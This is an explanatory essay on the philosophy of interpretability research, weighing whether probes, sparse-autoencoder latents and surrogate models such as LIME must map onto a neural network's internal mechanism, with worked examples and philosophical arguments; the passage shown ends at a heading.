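# Must probes, dictionary features and surrogate models correspond to the inside of a neural network?

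## The three constructs and the question of what they describe

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs are good enough. Developers choose the procedure and the data but not the resulting computation, and for large networks they mostly do not know what that computation is. Interpretability research tries to find out, and its mechanistic branch studies the internal computation as well as the inputs and outputs.

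Researchers can seldom answer questions about a neural network from its parameters alone, so they build tools to help. A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen property from the numbers inside the network. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks those numbers up into a few items from a large learned dictionary. A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that imitates all or part of the network, and researchers study it instead. All three are constructs with their own training runs, settings and errors. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such a construct must correspond to something inside the network before it can explain anything, or whether it can explain as idealizations, fictions and instruments do elsewhere in science.

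The practice is older than present-day AI. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) begins its history with the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. That paper includes a weight-by-weight inspection of a small network. During the 1990s, other researchers wrote programs that extracted rules or decision trees from networks, until the networks and the resulting lists of rules grew too large for anyone to follow. Probes spread with the first large language models in the late 2010s, and sparse autoencoders followed from about 2023.

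### Activations, layers and directions

A network processes an input in *layers*, each of which computes one list of numbers from another. The list at one internal site for one input is an *activation*, a vector $h$ with $d$ entries. In a large language model, $d$ is in the thousands. A single entry is a *neuron*.

Current language models are mostly transformers, an architecture in which each layer adds something to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, with some normalization left out, as

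$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The attention module (Attn) moves information between positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Most probes and many SAEs work on the running total, called the *residual stream*.

An activation $h$ with $d$ entries is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and we can measure how far it extends along any line through the origin. A *direction* is a vector $w$ of length one, and the extent of $h$ along it is the dot product $w \cdot h$. If $h = (3, 4)$, the two neurons have values 3 and 4, and the extent along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. A neuron is therefore a direction that lies along a coordinate axis. Mueller and colleagues explain that the axes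 come with the network and anyone can list them, whereas finding the right direction off the axes takes an additional tool such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

Researchers have reasons to look at directions other than those of individual neurons. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. In the residual stream, no operation singles out the axes, so one could rotate the coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and have the same computation. The neurons may therefore not be the right parts into which to divide the network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) use an old philosophical phrase to ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". Researchers usually use SAEs to split the network into components first and then look for what each one does. They use probes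 when they start from a concept and look for a component that goes with it.

### Probes

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on inputs whose labels she knows (whether a word is a noun, for instance), stores the activations at one site, and fits

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + c).$$

The matrix $W$ and the offset $c$ are parameters of the probe, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The function $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ has a single row, so the probe consists of one direction and a threshold.

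If the probe does well on new inputs, the property is *decodable* from the activation, in this case by a linear rule. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show whether the network depends on the property. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing.

### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

Unlike probes, which can find only what someone has labelled, SAEs need no labels. But they rely on a stronger assumption about how networks store information, which is that an activation is roughly a sum of directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. Each $\phi_i$ represents a concept, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. The *superposition hypothesis* adds that there are many more directions ($m$) than dimensions ($d$).

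The directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some interference is unavoidable, but it does little harm as long as few of them are active at once. For example, two dimensions can carry three items as directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along that direction and $-0.5$ along each of the others, so a cut-off at zero recovers the right answer. On this hypothesis, we should expect polysemantic neurons, since each neuron's axis overlaps with many of the directions.

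An SAE tries to undo the packing. An encoder computes a long list of coefficients $z = E(h)$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = c + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the learned directions. There are usually several times as many columns as the activation has entries. The standard training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - c - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right].$$

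The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients (the *L1 norm*), which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Researchers want few non-zero coefficients, but they penalize the sizes because the number of non-zero coefficients (the *L0*) is flat almost everywhere and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. They also usually fix the length of every column of $D$ at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and stretching the columns, with no gain in sparsity. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

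A *latent* is one unit of the dictionary together with its direction. Many papers call it a feature, but that name assumes the correspondence that is in dispute. Here *latent* means the product of the method, whatever it turns out to pick out, and *feature* means the thing in the network that someone claims a latent or a probe direction picks out. Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for a feature, requiring that its activation both predict the concept and make a causal difference to the network's behaviour. The objective above includes no term for causal effects or for the rest of the network. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, observe that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering a particular underlying structure.

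Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Nor do interpretable latents, which dictionary methods can return even without superposition.

### Surrogates, whole and partial

A surrogate of a whole network treats the network as a teacher. One feeds inputs to the network, records its outputs, and trains a decision tree, a rule list or a sparse linear model to give the same outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) names TREPAN, a tree-extraction method that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, as an early case. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*. For a network $f$, a surrogate $s$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*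 (2023) defines it for classification as the share of inputs on which the two agree:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[s(x_i) = f(x_i)\right].$$

For numerical outputs a measure of closeness takes the place of exact agreement.

A surrogate's fidelity score can change with the inputs used to measure it. The score measures how closely the surrogate matches the network, not how accurately it predicts the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to regression networks and found several that matched the network closely yet predicted the data worse than linear models trained directly on the data. How much fidelity is enough is largely a matter of convention. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports an average fidelity of 89% for decision trees that imitate deep networks, and calls such a tree "trustworthy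 as an explanatory tool in most cases". Those networks had been trained with a reward for being close to a tree.

A surrogate can also stand in for one component. The main example is the *transcoder*, which has nearly the same form as an SAE but a different target. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder takes the input of a component, usually an MLP, and predicts the component's output:

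$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + c_{\text{in}}), \qquad h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}} z + c_{\text{out}},$$

with $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function and the same kind of sparsity penalty on $z$. It is thus a candidate account of a step in the computation, where an SAE describes only a state. Researchers can also put transcoders into the network in place of the original components, which gives a *replacement model*.

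### Instrument, part or model

These constructs can play three quite different roles in an explanation, and the role depends on the use that someone makes of them.

A probe is most naturally seen as a measuring instrument. A thermometer works if its reading varies with temperature and with little else, and it does not need to resemble the heat it measures. Similarly, a probe can give a sound reading of an activation even if the network contains nothing like a probe.

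Researchers more often treat latents as real parts of the network. A researcher who writes that a network recognizes a dog breed by means of latent 4,012 claims that a breed feature exists and that the network uses it in its computation. If no such feature exists, the claim is false, however well the latent correlates with pictures of the breed.

A surrogate is a model of the network in the way that an engineer's scale model is a model of a harbour. It can be wrong in many respects and still be useful, provided its users know which respects matter. Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal algorithms, so either the surrogate or the original may contain a mechanism that the other lacks.

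The pairings are loose. A researcher who adds a probe's direction to an activation to change what the network does is treating the direction as a part. An SAE as a whole is a model of the activations at one site, but a single latent can be used as an instrument, such as an alarm in a monitoring system. Problems arise when researchers give a construct a new role without gathering new evidence.

### Four grades of correspondence

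"Corresponds to the network" can mean at least four things, and most of the disputes turn on which one is at issue.

The weakest correspondence is *same outputs*, which means that the construct and the network (or the component it imitates) give the same results on a stated set of inputs. Fidelity measures only this, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the two work the same way inside. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest, a model which pools the votes of many decision trees, can be compiled into a single tree that gives identical outputs on every input without taking votes.

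*Information present* means that a stated kind of decoder can recover the property from the activation. *Information used* means that the network's output also depends on that information, by way of that activation, when the network runs as usual. To establish this, one normally has to intervene by changing the activation and observing what follows.

The most demanding grade, *same parts and operations*, requires each variable in the construct to match a part of the network and each dependence between variables to match a causal relation between those parts. Some philosophers hold that a mechanistic explanation must meet this standard, a thesis known as the mapping requirement.

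Success at one grade of correspondence does not generally carry over to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies open language models that stand in for closed ones, and separates observational, causal and structural agreement. It found that neither agreement in predictions nor agreement in mechanism guaranteed agreement about which inputs mattered. Usefulness is separate from correspondence. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent can remain useful for controlling a network after the account of its role in the mechanism has failed.

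### A network with two bits

The differences are easy to see in a network small enough to check by hand. Its hidden state is a pair of bits, $(a, b)$, and its output is $a$, so nothing downstream depends on $b$. The two bits agree on 90% of inputs in the data.

| State $(a, b)$ | Share of inputs | Output | L1 cost, latents for $a$ and $b$ | L1 cost with "both" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45% | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
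| (1, 0) | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 5% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1.0 | 0.74 |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network represents $b$. A probe on the coordinate that holds $b$ predicts it with 100% accuracy. Yet the network does not use $b$, since flipping it by hand leaves the output unchanged. A probe on the coordinate that holds $a$ also predicts $b$, with 90% accuracy, because the two bits usually agree. This second probe could mislead her more seriously. If she takes its direction to be the network's representation of $b$ and sets that coordinate from 1 to 0, the output changes because she has changed $a$, but she may conclude that the network uses $b$.

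The surrogate "output $b$" matches the network on 90% of inputs, slightly above the average that *Regional Tree Regularization* reports for its trees, but it uses only the bit that the network ignores. If the inputs change so that the bits become independent, each still equal to 1 half the time, fidelity drops to chance, 50%, even though the network is the same. The 90% therefore depended on the data as well as the network.

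The dictionary is the least obvious case. With one latent for $a$ and one for $b$, each with a direction of length one, the decoder rebuilds every state exactly. On average 1.0 latents are active, and the L1 cost is also 1.0. Now add a third latent for "both", pointing along the diagonal. A direction of length one needs a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, to reach the state (1, 1), which is less than the 2 that the separate latents cost. The average number of active latents falls to 0.55 and the L1 cost to

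$$0.45 \times \sqrt{2} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.74.$$

Reconstruction is still perfect, and an ordinary one-layer encoder can compute the new coefficients. The dictionary with "both" is therefore better by the standard objective, although the network never computes whether both bits are 1. Correlation between the bits makes the reduction in the L1 penalty larger, but with independent bits the penalty would still fall from 1.0 to about 0.85.

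Real SAEs may not always merge features in this way, because the example gives the dictionary a spare latent. With only two latents, the exact solution with the lowest sparsity penalty is the pair $a$ and $b$. Experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, also show that merging depends on the settings. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), a dictionary with too few latents mixed correlated features when the sparsity penalty was weak, but kept them apart when the penalty was strong and the correlation mild. A dictionary with as many latents as features learned the true features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used five features, of which two were active on average. An SAE that allowed two active latents recovered all five, while SAEs that allowed fewer learned latents that blended features according to their correlations. *MetaSAEs* (2026) discourages composites directly by adding a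 training penalty on latents that decompose into others. For a large language model, though, nobody knows how many true features there are or how many are active at a time, so nobody can use those numbers to set the width and sparsity.

One could call the "both" latent a mistake, since no step of the computation involves it. One could also say it captures something real, because the bits occur together on 45% of inputs and the dictionary that includes it describes the network's states exactly and more briefly than the network's own coordinates do. Does such a description explain the network, or must an explanation refer to the parts that carry out the computation?

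## The case that a mechanistic explanation must map onto parts of the network

The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, hold that an explanation of how a system behaves must refer to its working parts. They developed this view mainly for biology and neuroscience, and other philosophers have since applied it to neural networks.

### What a mechanism is

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) collects the standard definitions. Stuart Glennan defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver prefer the terms *entities* for the parts and *activities* for what the parts do. The organization of the parts also matters, and a mechanism is always the mechanism of a particular phenomenon.

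The usual example is the nerve impulse. When a neuron receives a strong enough signal, sodium channels in its membrane open and sodium ions rush in, raising the voltage across the membrane. Potassium channels then open, potassium ions flow out, and the voltage falls. The channels and ions are entities, opening and diffusing are activities, and the order in which the channels open is part of the organization.

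### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this idea into a test for models, the model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint or *3M*. A model that fails it may describe or predict a phenomenon but does not explain it. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, sets out its two clauses before criticizing them. In paraphrase:

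- (a) The model's variables must stand for things in the mechanism behind the phenomenon, such as its components, their activities or their arrangement.
- (b) The dependencies between the variables must match causal relations between the components.

The surrogate "output $b$" fails both clauses for the two-bit network, whose output is $a$. The surrogate's one variable corresponds to a coordinate of the network, but that coordinate plays no part in producing the output, so clause (a) fails. Clause (b) fails because changing $b$ does not change the output.

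A model can also have the right variables and still fail clause (b). Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives the example of a pendulum. For small swings, its period $T$ and length $L$ satisfy

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}, \qquad\text{or equally}\qquad L = \frac{gT^2}{4\pi^2},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Both equations are correct, but the length determines the period and not the other way round. The algebra leaves the causal direction open, so someone has to add it, and may get it wrong.

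### Why prediction is not enough

Many models predict well without explaining. A barometer can be used to forecast sunshine, but it does not explain the weather. An unbeatable tic-tac-toe machine can be built out of Tinkertoys, but nobody thinks its gears explain how people play. Craver concedes that such examples cannot settle whether predictive models *ought* to count as explanations, so he adds a practical argument. A predictive model summarizes how a system behaves, while a model of the mechanism also indicates when that behaviour would change, which makes it more useful for controlling the system. It lets us answer more of what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

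Craver supports this with experiments on chimpanzees by Daniel Povinelli. The animals could use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli used a tube with a small trap in the bottom, three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farthest from the peanut, which kept the peanut out of the trap. When he turned the tube over so that the trap was harmless, they still inserted the stick at the far end. They had learned a rule that worked, apparently without understanding why. A surrogate fitted to a network's ordinary inputs may have the same limitation, and its fidelity score on those inputs would not reveal it.

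This argument supports a difference of degree between predictive models and mechanistic explanations. Predictive models answer some what-if questions, and Craver calls them "at best shallow explanations", which is milder than saying they explain nothing. The argument also depends on an account of the real parts being more useful, which could be false in a particular case. If a surrogate with invented parts gave better control of a network, Craver's practical defence would not support the mechanist's view in that case.

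### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Craver calls an incomplete model of a mechanism a *mechanism sketch*. A *how-possibly* model describes parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed, but there is little evidence that they do. A *how-actually* model describes the parts that in fact produce it. *How-plausibly* models fall between these two and fit what researchers know about the parts so far.

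His main case is the equation for the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952:

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l).$$

The total current $I$ through the membrane is the sum of a current that charges it and separate currents for potassium, sodium and a small leak. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ govern how easily ions pass, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose them and their powers to fit the measurements. They also pictured sodium flowing when three "activation" particles had moved into place, each with probability $m$, and no "inactivation" particle was in the way, which has probability $h$. The joint probability is $m^3h$.

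Hodgkin and Huxley's equation predicted the nerve impulse in detail and helped win them a Nobel Prize. But they wrote that its success was no evidence for the particles they had proposed, because equations of a very different form could probably have fitted as well. Craver regards the particles as a useful fiction, part of a how-possibly model. The how-actually account came later, when other researchers isolated the ion channels and worked out how they open and close. Some terms of the equation did turn out to correspond imperfectly to features of the channels, which Craver calls fortuitous. So a construct can be partly right about a system's components before anyone has good reason to think it is.

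Craver also warns about *filler terms* such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can name an activity without describing it. Interpretability researchers often use these words, and a claim such as "this latent encodes sarcasm" may be a finding about how a network works or may hide a gap in the explanation.

Craver gives five criteria for telling real parts from fictions, but no fixed threshold for how much evidence is enough. The criteria apply fairly directly to latents.

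| Criterion | Sodium channels | A comparable test for a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cluster of properties | Known structure, subtypes and response to voltage | Same meaning and effects across many inputs |
| Detectable by independent methods | Visible to X-rays, electron microscopes and electrical recording | Other methods find the same direction |
| Usable for changing other parts | Manipulating them alters the membrane's voltage | Changing it alters later activations |
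| Plausible in the circumstances | Present in healthy neurons | Active on ordinary inputs |
| Relevant to the phenomenon | Blocking them prevents the impulse | Removing it changes the behaviour in question |

### Neural networks as mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a complex network much as biologists study an organism. They should describe its *functional organisation*, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter to its behaviour. Training creates these components, so a diagram of the architecture does not show them.

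Kästner and Crook's main argument concerns safety. Nobody can test a network on every possible input, so people need another way to anticipate failures. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on the writing. Researchers who looked inside found neurons sensitive to both images and text, which made the error easy to understand. Kästner and Crook make a similar point about LIME, a method that fits a linear surrogate to show which features mattered to a classification. They accept that LIME helps people compare classifiers, but argue that it does not show how the network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs.

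Mechanists find the parts of a system in three steps. *Decomposition* breaks a capacity into simpler functions, *localization* assigns each function to a part of the system, and *recomposition* rebuilds the system from the description. Kästner and Crook find all three in a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and his colleagues. The team generated images that strongly excited particular neurons and used them to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families. They then traced the weights between the families and found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters in which simple edge filters fed detectors of lines and early curves, which fed the curve detectors. Tests with artificial images helped rule out the possibility that the neurons were detecting a few specific curved objects. Finally, one member of the team followed the description to set the weights of a new network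 by hand, and the new network responded to curves much as InceptionV1 does.

The hand-built network shows that the described algorithm can detect curves, but that result alone would make the explanation only a how-possibly one. The traced weights are better evidence that it is a how-actually explanation, because they belong to InceptionV1 itself.

A stricter mechanist might deny that a neural network is a mechanism, because it is a mathematical object and a complete mechanistic explanation would specify physical structure. The network is usually simulated by matrix operations on a chip that contains no physical neurons. Rabiza replies, following Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver, that functional descriptions can serve as mechanism sketches. The same computation can run on many kinds of hardware, so for most purposes an explanation can leave the hardware out. He allows exceptions, such as a large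 model that performs badly because it runs on a phone.

This reply is sound, but it covers only certain kinds of omission. Someone who asks how a network detects curves loses little if the answer leaves out the voltages in the chip, but much more if it leaves out a step of the computation. Being allowed to omit detail also does not justify including parts that the network lacks.

Rabiza treats the latents of SAEs as candidate components. He cites work by Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. A human evaluator who did not know which was which found the latents considerably easier to interpret than the neurons. However, ease of interpretation depends partly on the reader, and latents could be easy to interpret without corresponding to anything in the network. Rabiza also reports that activating particular latents had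 predictable effects on the model's behaviour, which bears more directly on clause (b).

### Do networks contain their own explanations?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as seeking explanations that are *model-level* (about the network itself), *ontic* (about things that really exist in it), *causal-mechanistic* (step-by-step accounts of how causes produce the output) and *falsifiable* (open to refutation by experiment). This definition requires a form of correspondence, so it would exclude a surrogate that only matches outputs, however accurate it was.

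Such a definition needs something for explanations to be right or wrong about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalizes to new inputs must have picked up some structure from its training data, and that its internal computations therefore amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They call the idealized version of this the *ur-explanation*. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice they compare activations. If an explanation $E$ implies the intermediate states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and the network's activations are $x_1, x_2, \dots$, then $E$ is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that

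$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i.$$

This is stricter than agreement in outputs, which they call behavioural faithfulness. A decision tree with perfect fidelity could fail it at every layer.

Requiring an explanation to match the network's activations may still not be strict enough to identify the parts. Two dictionaries for the two-bit network, one with the "both" latent and one without, reconstruct its states exactly. If we add to each the instruction to output the first coordinate, the two explanations imply identical states at every layer and score equally well. We therefore cannot tell from matching activations alone which dictionary describes the ur-explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue is unique.

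Having an internal process is also different from containing an explanation. Every network has an internal process, even one that has memorized its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks may rely on memorized answers or collections of unreliable rules of thumb, and that the ur-explanations of such networks would not be very interesting. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize, which they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. If this conjecture is false, explanatory faithfulness could still be well defined, but faithful explanations might be of no use to anyone.

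### What counts as a part?

Clause (a) refers to components, but it is not obvious what the components of a neural network are. Kästner and Crook allow them to include circuits spread over several layers and subspaces of the activations. Parts need not be compact in other sciences either. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* defines the boundaries of a subsystem by how strongly its elements interact, however far apart they are. It also argues that a psychological model can be complete without being mapped onto neurons. By the same reasoning, a circuit-level account of a network could be complete without specifying a role for each neuron.

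But if any pattern can be a part, the requirement becomes too easy to meet. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, try to loosen 3M without making it trivial. They add that a model must be *runnable*, meaning that it performs the task on new inputs and predicts what the real system does. This helps set the level of detail, because a model of vision that treated each brain area as a single unit would leave out too much to recognize anything from pixels. But runnability cannot replace the mapping requirement, since many surrogates are runnable too.

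Cao and Yamins also add a *similarity transform*. No two monkeys have matching sets of neurons, so neuroscientists compare their brains by allowing a systematic conversion between the two sets of recordings. Cao and Yamins propose holding models to the same standard, allowing the kind of conversion needed to predict one animal's brain area from another's.

The choice of permitted conversions has large consequences. Suppose that the two-bit network stores its state in rotated form, with neurons

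$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and that its output step computes $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, which equals $a$. Neither neuron holds $a$, although the network gives the same outputs as before. If we permit rotations, $a$ is a direction in this network and the two versions have the same parts. If we permit any function at all, we can also obtain the product $ab = (u^2 - v^2)/2$, which neither network computes. The conversion would then be doing work that the explanation credits to the network. Causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler algorithm, needs a map of this kind as well.

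### Explanations without mapping

Ross objects that some good explanations in neuroscience do not map onto a mechanism. Her subject is dynamical models, which describe a neuron by a few variables that change over time:

$$\dot V = f(V, n), \qquad \dot n = g(V, n).$$

Here $V$ stands for whatever drives the voltage up and $n$ for whatever brings it back down. Neurons with different ion channels can show the same qualitative behaviour, so a list of one neuron's channels would not explain why they all share it. Ross relies on an account of *minimal models* by the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, who argue that a very simple model can explain a pattern common to many systems if one can show why the differences between those systems do not affect the pattern. The explanation does not depend on the model's parts resembling the parts of any one system.

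Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a related objection from the study of vision. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges in a way that fits a Gabor function, a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped curve. This function gives the best possible trade-off between precision about where something is and precision about its spatial frequency, roughly how fine its detail is. An argument from efficient coding can therefore explain why a visual system would have such neurons, and what would change if it needed a different trade-off, without describing the cells and connections that produce the response.

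Kaplan offers mechanists a partial reply in *Moving parts*, arguing that dynamical explanations are compatible with mechanistic ones because dynamical mathematics describes how activities within mechanisms unfold over time. This reply holds when the variables stand for something in the mechanism. It is weaker against Batterman and Rice, who argue that the details of the mechanism do not matter to the pattern.

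Much of the dispute disappears once we specify what is being explained. InceptionV1, like the visual cortex, has Gabor-like filters in its early layers, and efficient coding might explain why both have them. But to explain how InceptionV1 recognizes a curve, we still have to say what it does with those filters. These cases make Kaplan and Craver's stronger claim, that *all* explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic, look doubtful, but they don't undermine the claim that a *mechanistic* explanation must map onto the mechanism.

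### Mapping by degrees

Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds that models explain to the extent that they describe the responsible mechanism. Ross quotes him as requiring only that at least one variable in the model correspond to at least some of the mechanism's components and causal dependencies. On that reading, a surrogate with a hundred rules could pass even if only one of them mapped onto the network. A verdict on the whole model would then reveal little, so it would be better to ask which of its variables and dependencies map.

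Kaplan also holds that an explanation improves as one adds relevant detail about the mechanism. Neural networks challenge this view because AI researchers, unlike neuroscientists, can have all the detail, including every weight and activation, and still not understand the network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. Craver accepts that a complete description of a mechanism would be too unwieldy to enlighten anyone. Cao and Yamins address the problem by requiring a model to meet a separate condition of intelligibility in addition to the mapping.

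### What a probe, a dictionary and a surrogate would have to satisfy

If someone uses a probe's direction to explain a behaviour, the explanation must satisfy the model-to-mechanism mapping (3M) requirement. The direction must correspond to something in the network that helps produce the behaviour, and later steps of the computation must depend on it in the way the explanation describes. A probe used only as a measuring instrument need not satisfy 3M, because it is not offered as a model of the mechanism.

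For a dictionary, clause (a) applies to each latent that an explanation mentions. Some latents may pass while others fail, so a low reconstruction error for the whole dictionary does not show whether any particular latent passes. An SAE describes only states, so even a dictionary of real parts is at most a list of components, and researchers have to establish the causal relations that clause (b) requires separately.

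A surrogate model needs the most evidence, because it proposes both variables and dependencies between them. If a decision tree splits loan applicants by income and then by age, a mechanistic reading implies that the network computes something like those two conditions and combines them in the same way. The tree's fidelity to the network's outputs is not evidence that the network does either. A transcoder needs less evidence, because its input and output are at known sites in the network, but the latents between them must still be tested separately.

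### The choice of parts as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to propose a procedure for investigating these claims. They observe that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organized at whatever level their method gave promising results. For example, someone who trains an SAE finds latents and then explains the network in terms of latents. They recommend treating the choice of neurons, latents, circuits or larger patterns as a hypothesis and testing it against the neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, one can check whether the rest of the population carries it too. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task information after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. If a pattern across many neurons seems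 to matter, one can check whether a few of those neurons are enough.

Their other principles concern how researchers infer a mechanism from a finding. The choice of measurement affects what researchers find, so it is part of the evidence. Information may be present but unused. A component may affect a behaviour without having the role that researchers assign to it. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does.

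An explanation can give each component its correct role without showing how the components are organized. When experimenters briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity quickly returned to the pattern that preceded the movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the planning period ended. Each side could apparently restore the other, which a separate description of either side would have missed.

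Hu and colleagues' last principle is to look for what stays constant across conditions and then reconsider the original choice of parts. They cite evidence that SAEs trained independently on the same network can produce different latents that occupy much the same subspaces. The subspace is then a better candidate for a part of the network than any of the latents in it.

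## The case that idealized or fictional models can explain a network

A decision tree or linear model fitted to a network's outputs will usually fail the mapping requirement, but people use such models to explain networks anyway. Several philosophers defend the practice by pointing out that scientists in many fields explain things with models they know to be false.

### The rationalization objection

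In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, when the stakes are high, people should stop using a second model to explain a black box (a system whose workings nobody can follow). Such explanations "must be wrong", she wrote, because a second model that was completely faithful to the first would equal it, and nobody would need the first. The philosopher Páez quotes this reasoning in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI). Rudin recommends models that people can understand from the start, which she thinks are often about as accurate.

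Her argument shows only that if no readable model can match a network, any readable surrogate for it will be wrong on some inputs, and its users may not know which. An error on one input does not make the surrogate's explanation of another input wrong. Even a surrogate that matched the network on every input could have different parts and operations, as the random forest and its equivalent single tree showed.

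Boris Babic and his colleagues, writing about AI in health care, make a related charge. The reasons that a surrogate supplies after the fact may have nothing to do with what caused the prediction, so people who rely on them gain only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, names this the rationalization objection and gives it the form of an argument. In paraphrase:

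- P1. The explanation is a model that does not compute the same function as the black box.
- P2. The explanation is not perfectly faithful, so its predictions sometimes differ from those of the black box.
- P3. An explanation with both of these properties probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
- Conclusion. Such explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

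P1 is best read as a claim about the algorithm, since otherwise P2 would add nothing to it. The conclusion is weaker than Babic and his colleagues' claim, because it allows that a surrogate may give a little real understanding. Fleisher chose the weaker version because it is easier to defend and would still imply that surrogates are useless for their purpose. He accepts P1 and P2 but rejects P3.

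### How LIME works

Fleisher's main example is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues published in 2016. LIME explains one decision at a time. Suppose a classifier $f$ has labelled a photograph $x$ "cat". LIME makes many altered copies of the photograph with some patches greyed out, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results:

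$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The sum runs over the altered copies $z$. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complicated models, such as those that use many patches. The user sees the photograph with only the most important patches visible. For a loan application, LIME varies quantities such as salary and debt, and the user sees a bar chart of their weights.

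In the best-known result, Ribeiro's team applied LIME to a classifier that told wolves from huskies. LIME's pictures showed patches of snow and left out the animals, which suggested that the classifier was relying on the background. The team could tell that LIME was right because they had deliberately picked training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not.

### Fleisher's reply

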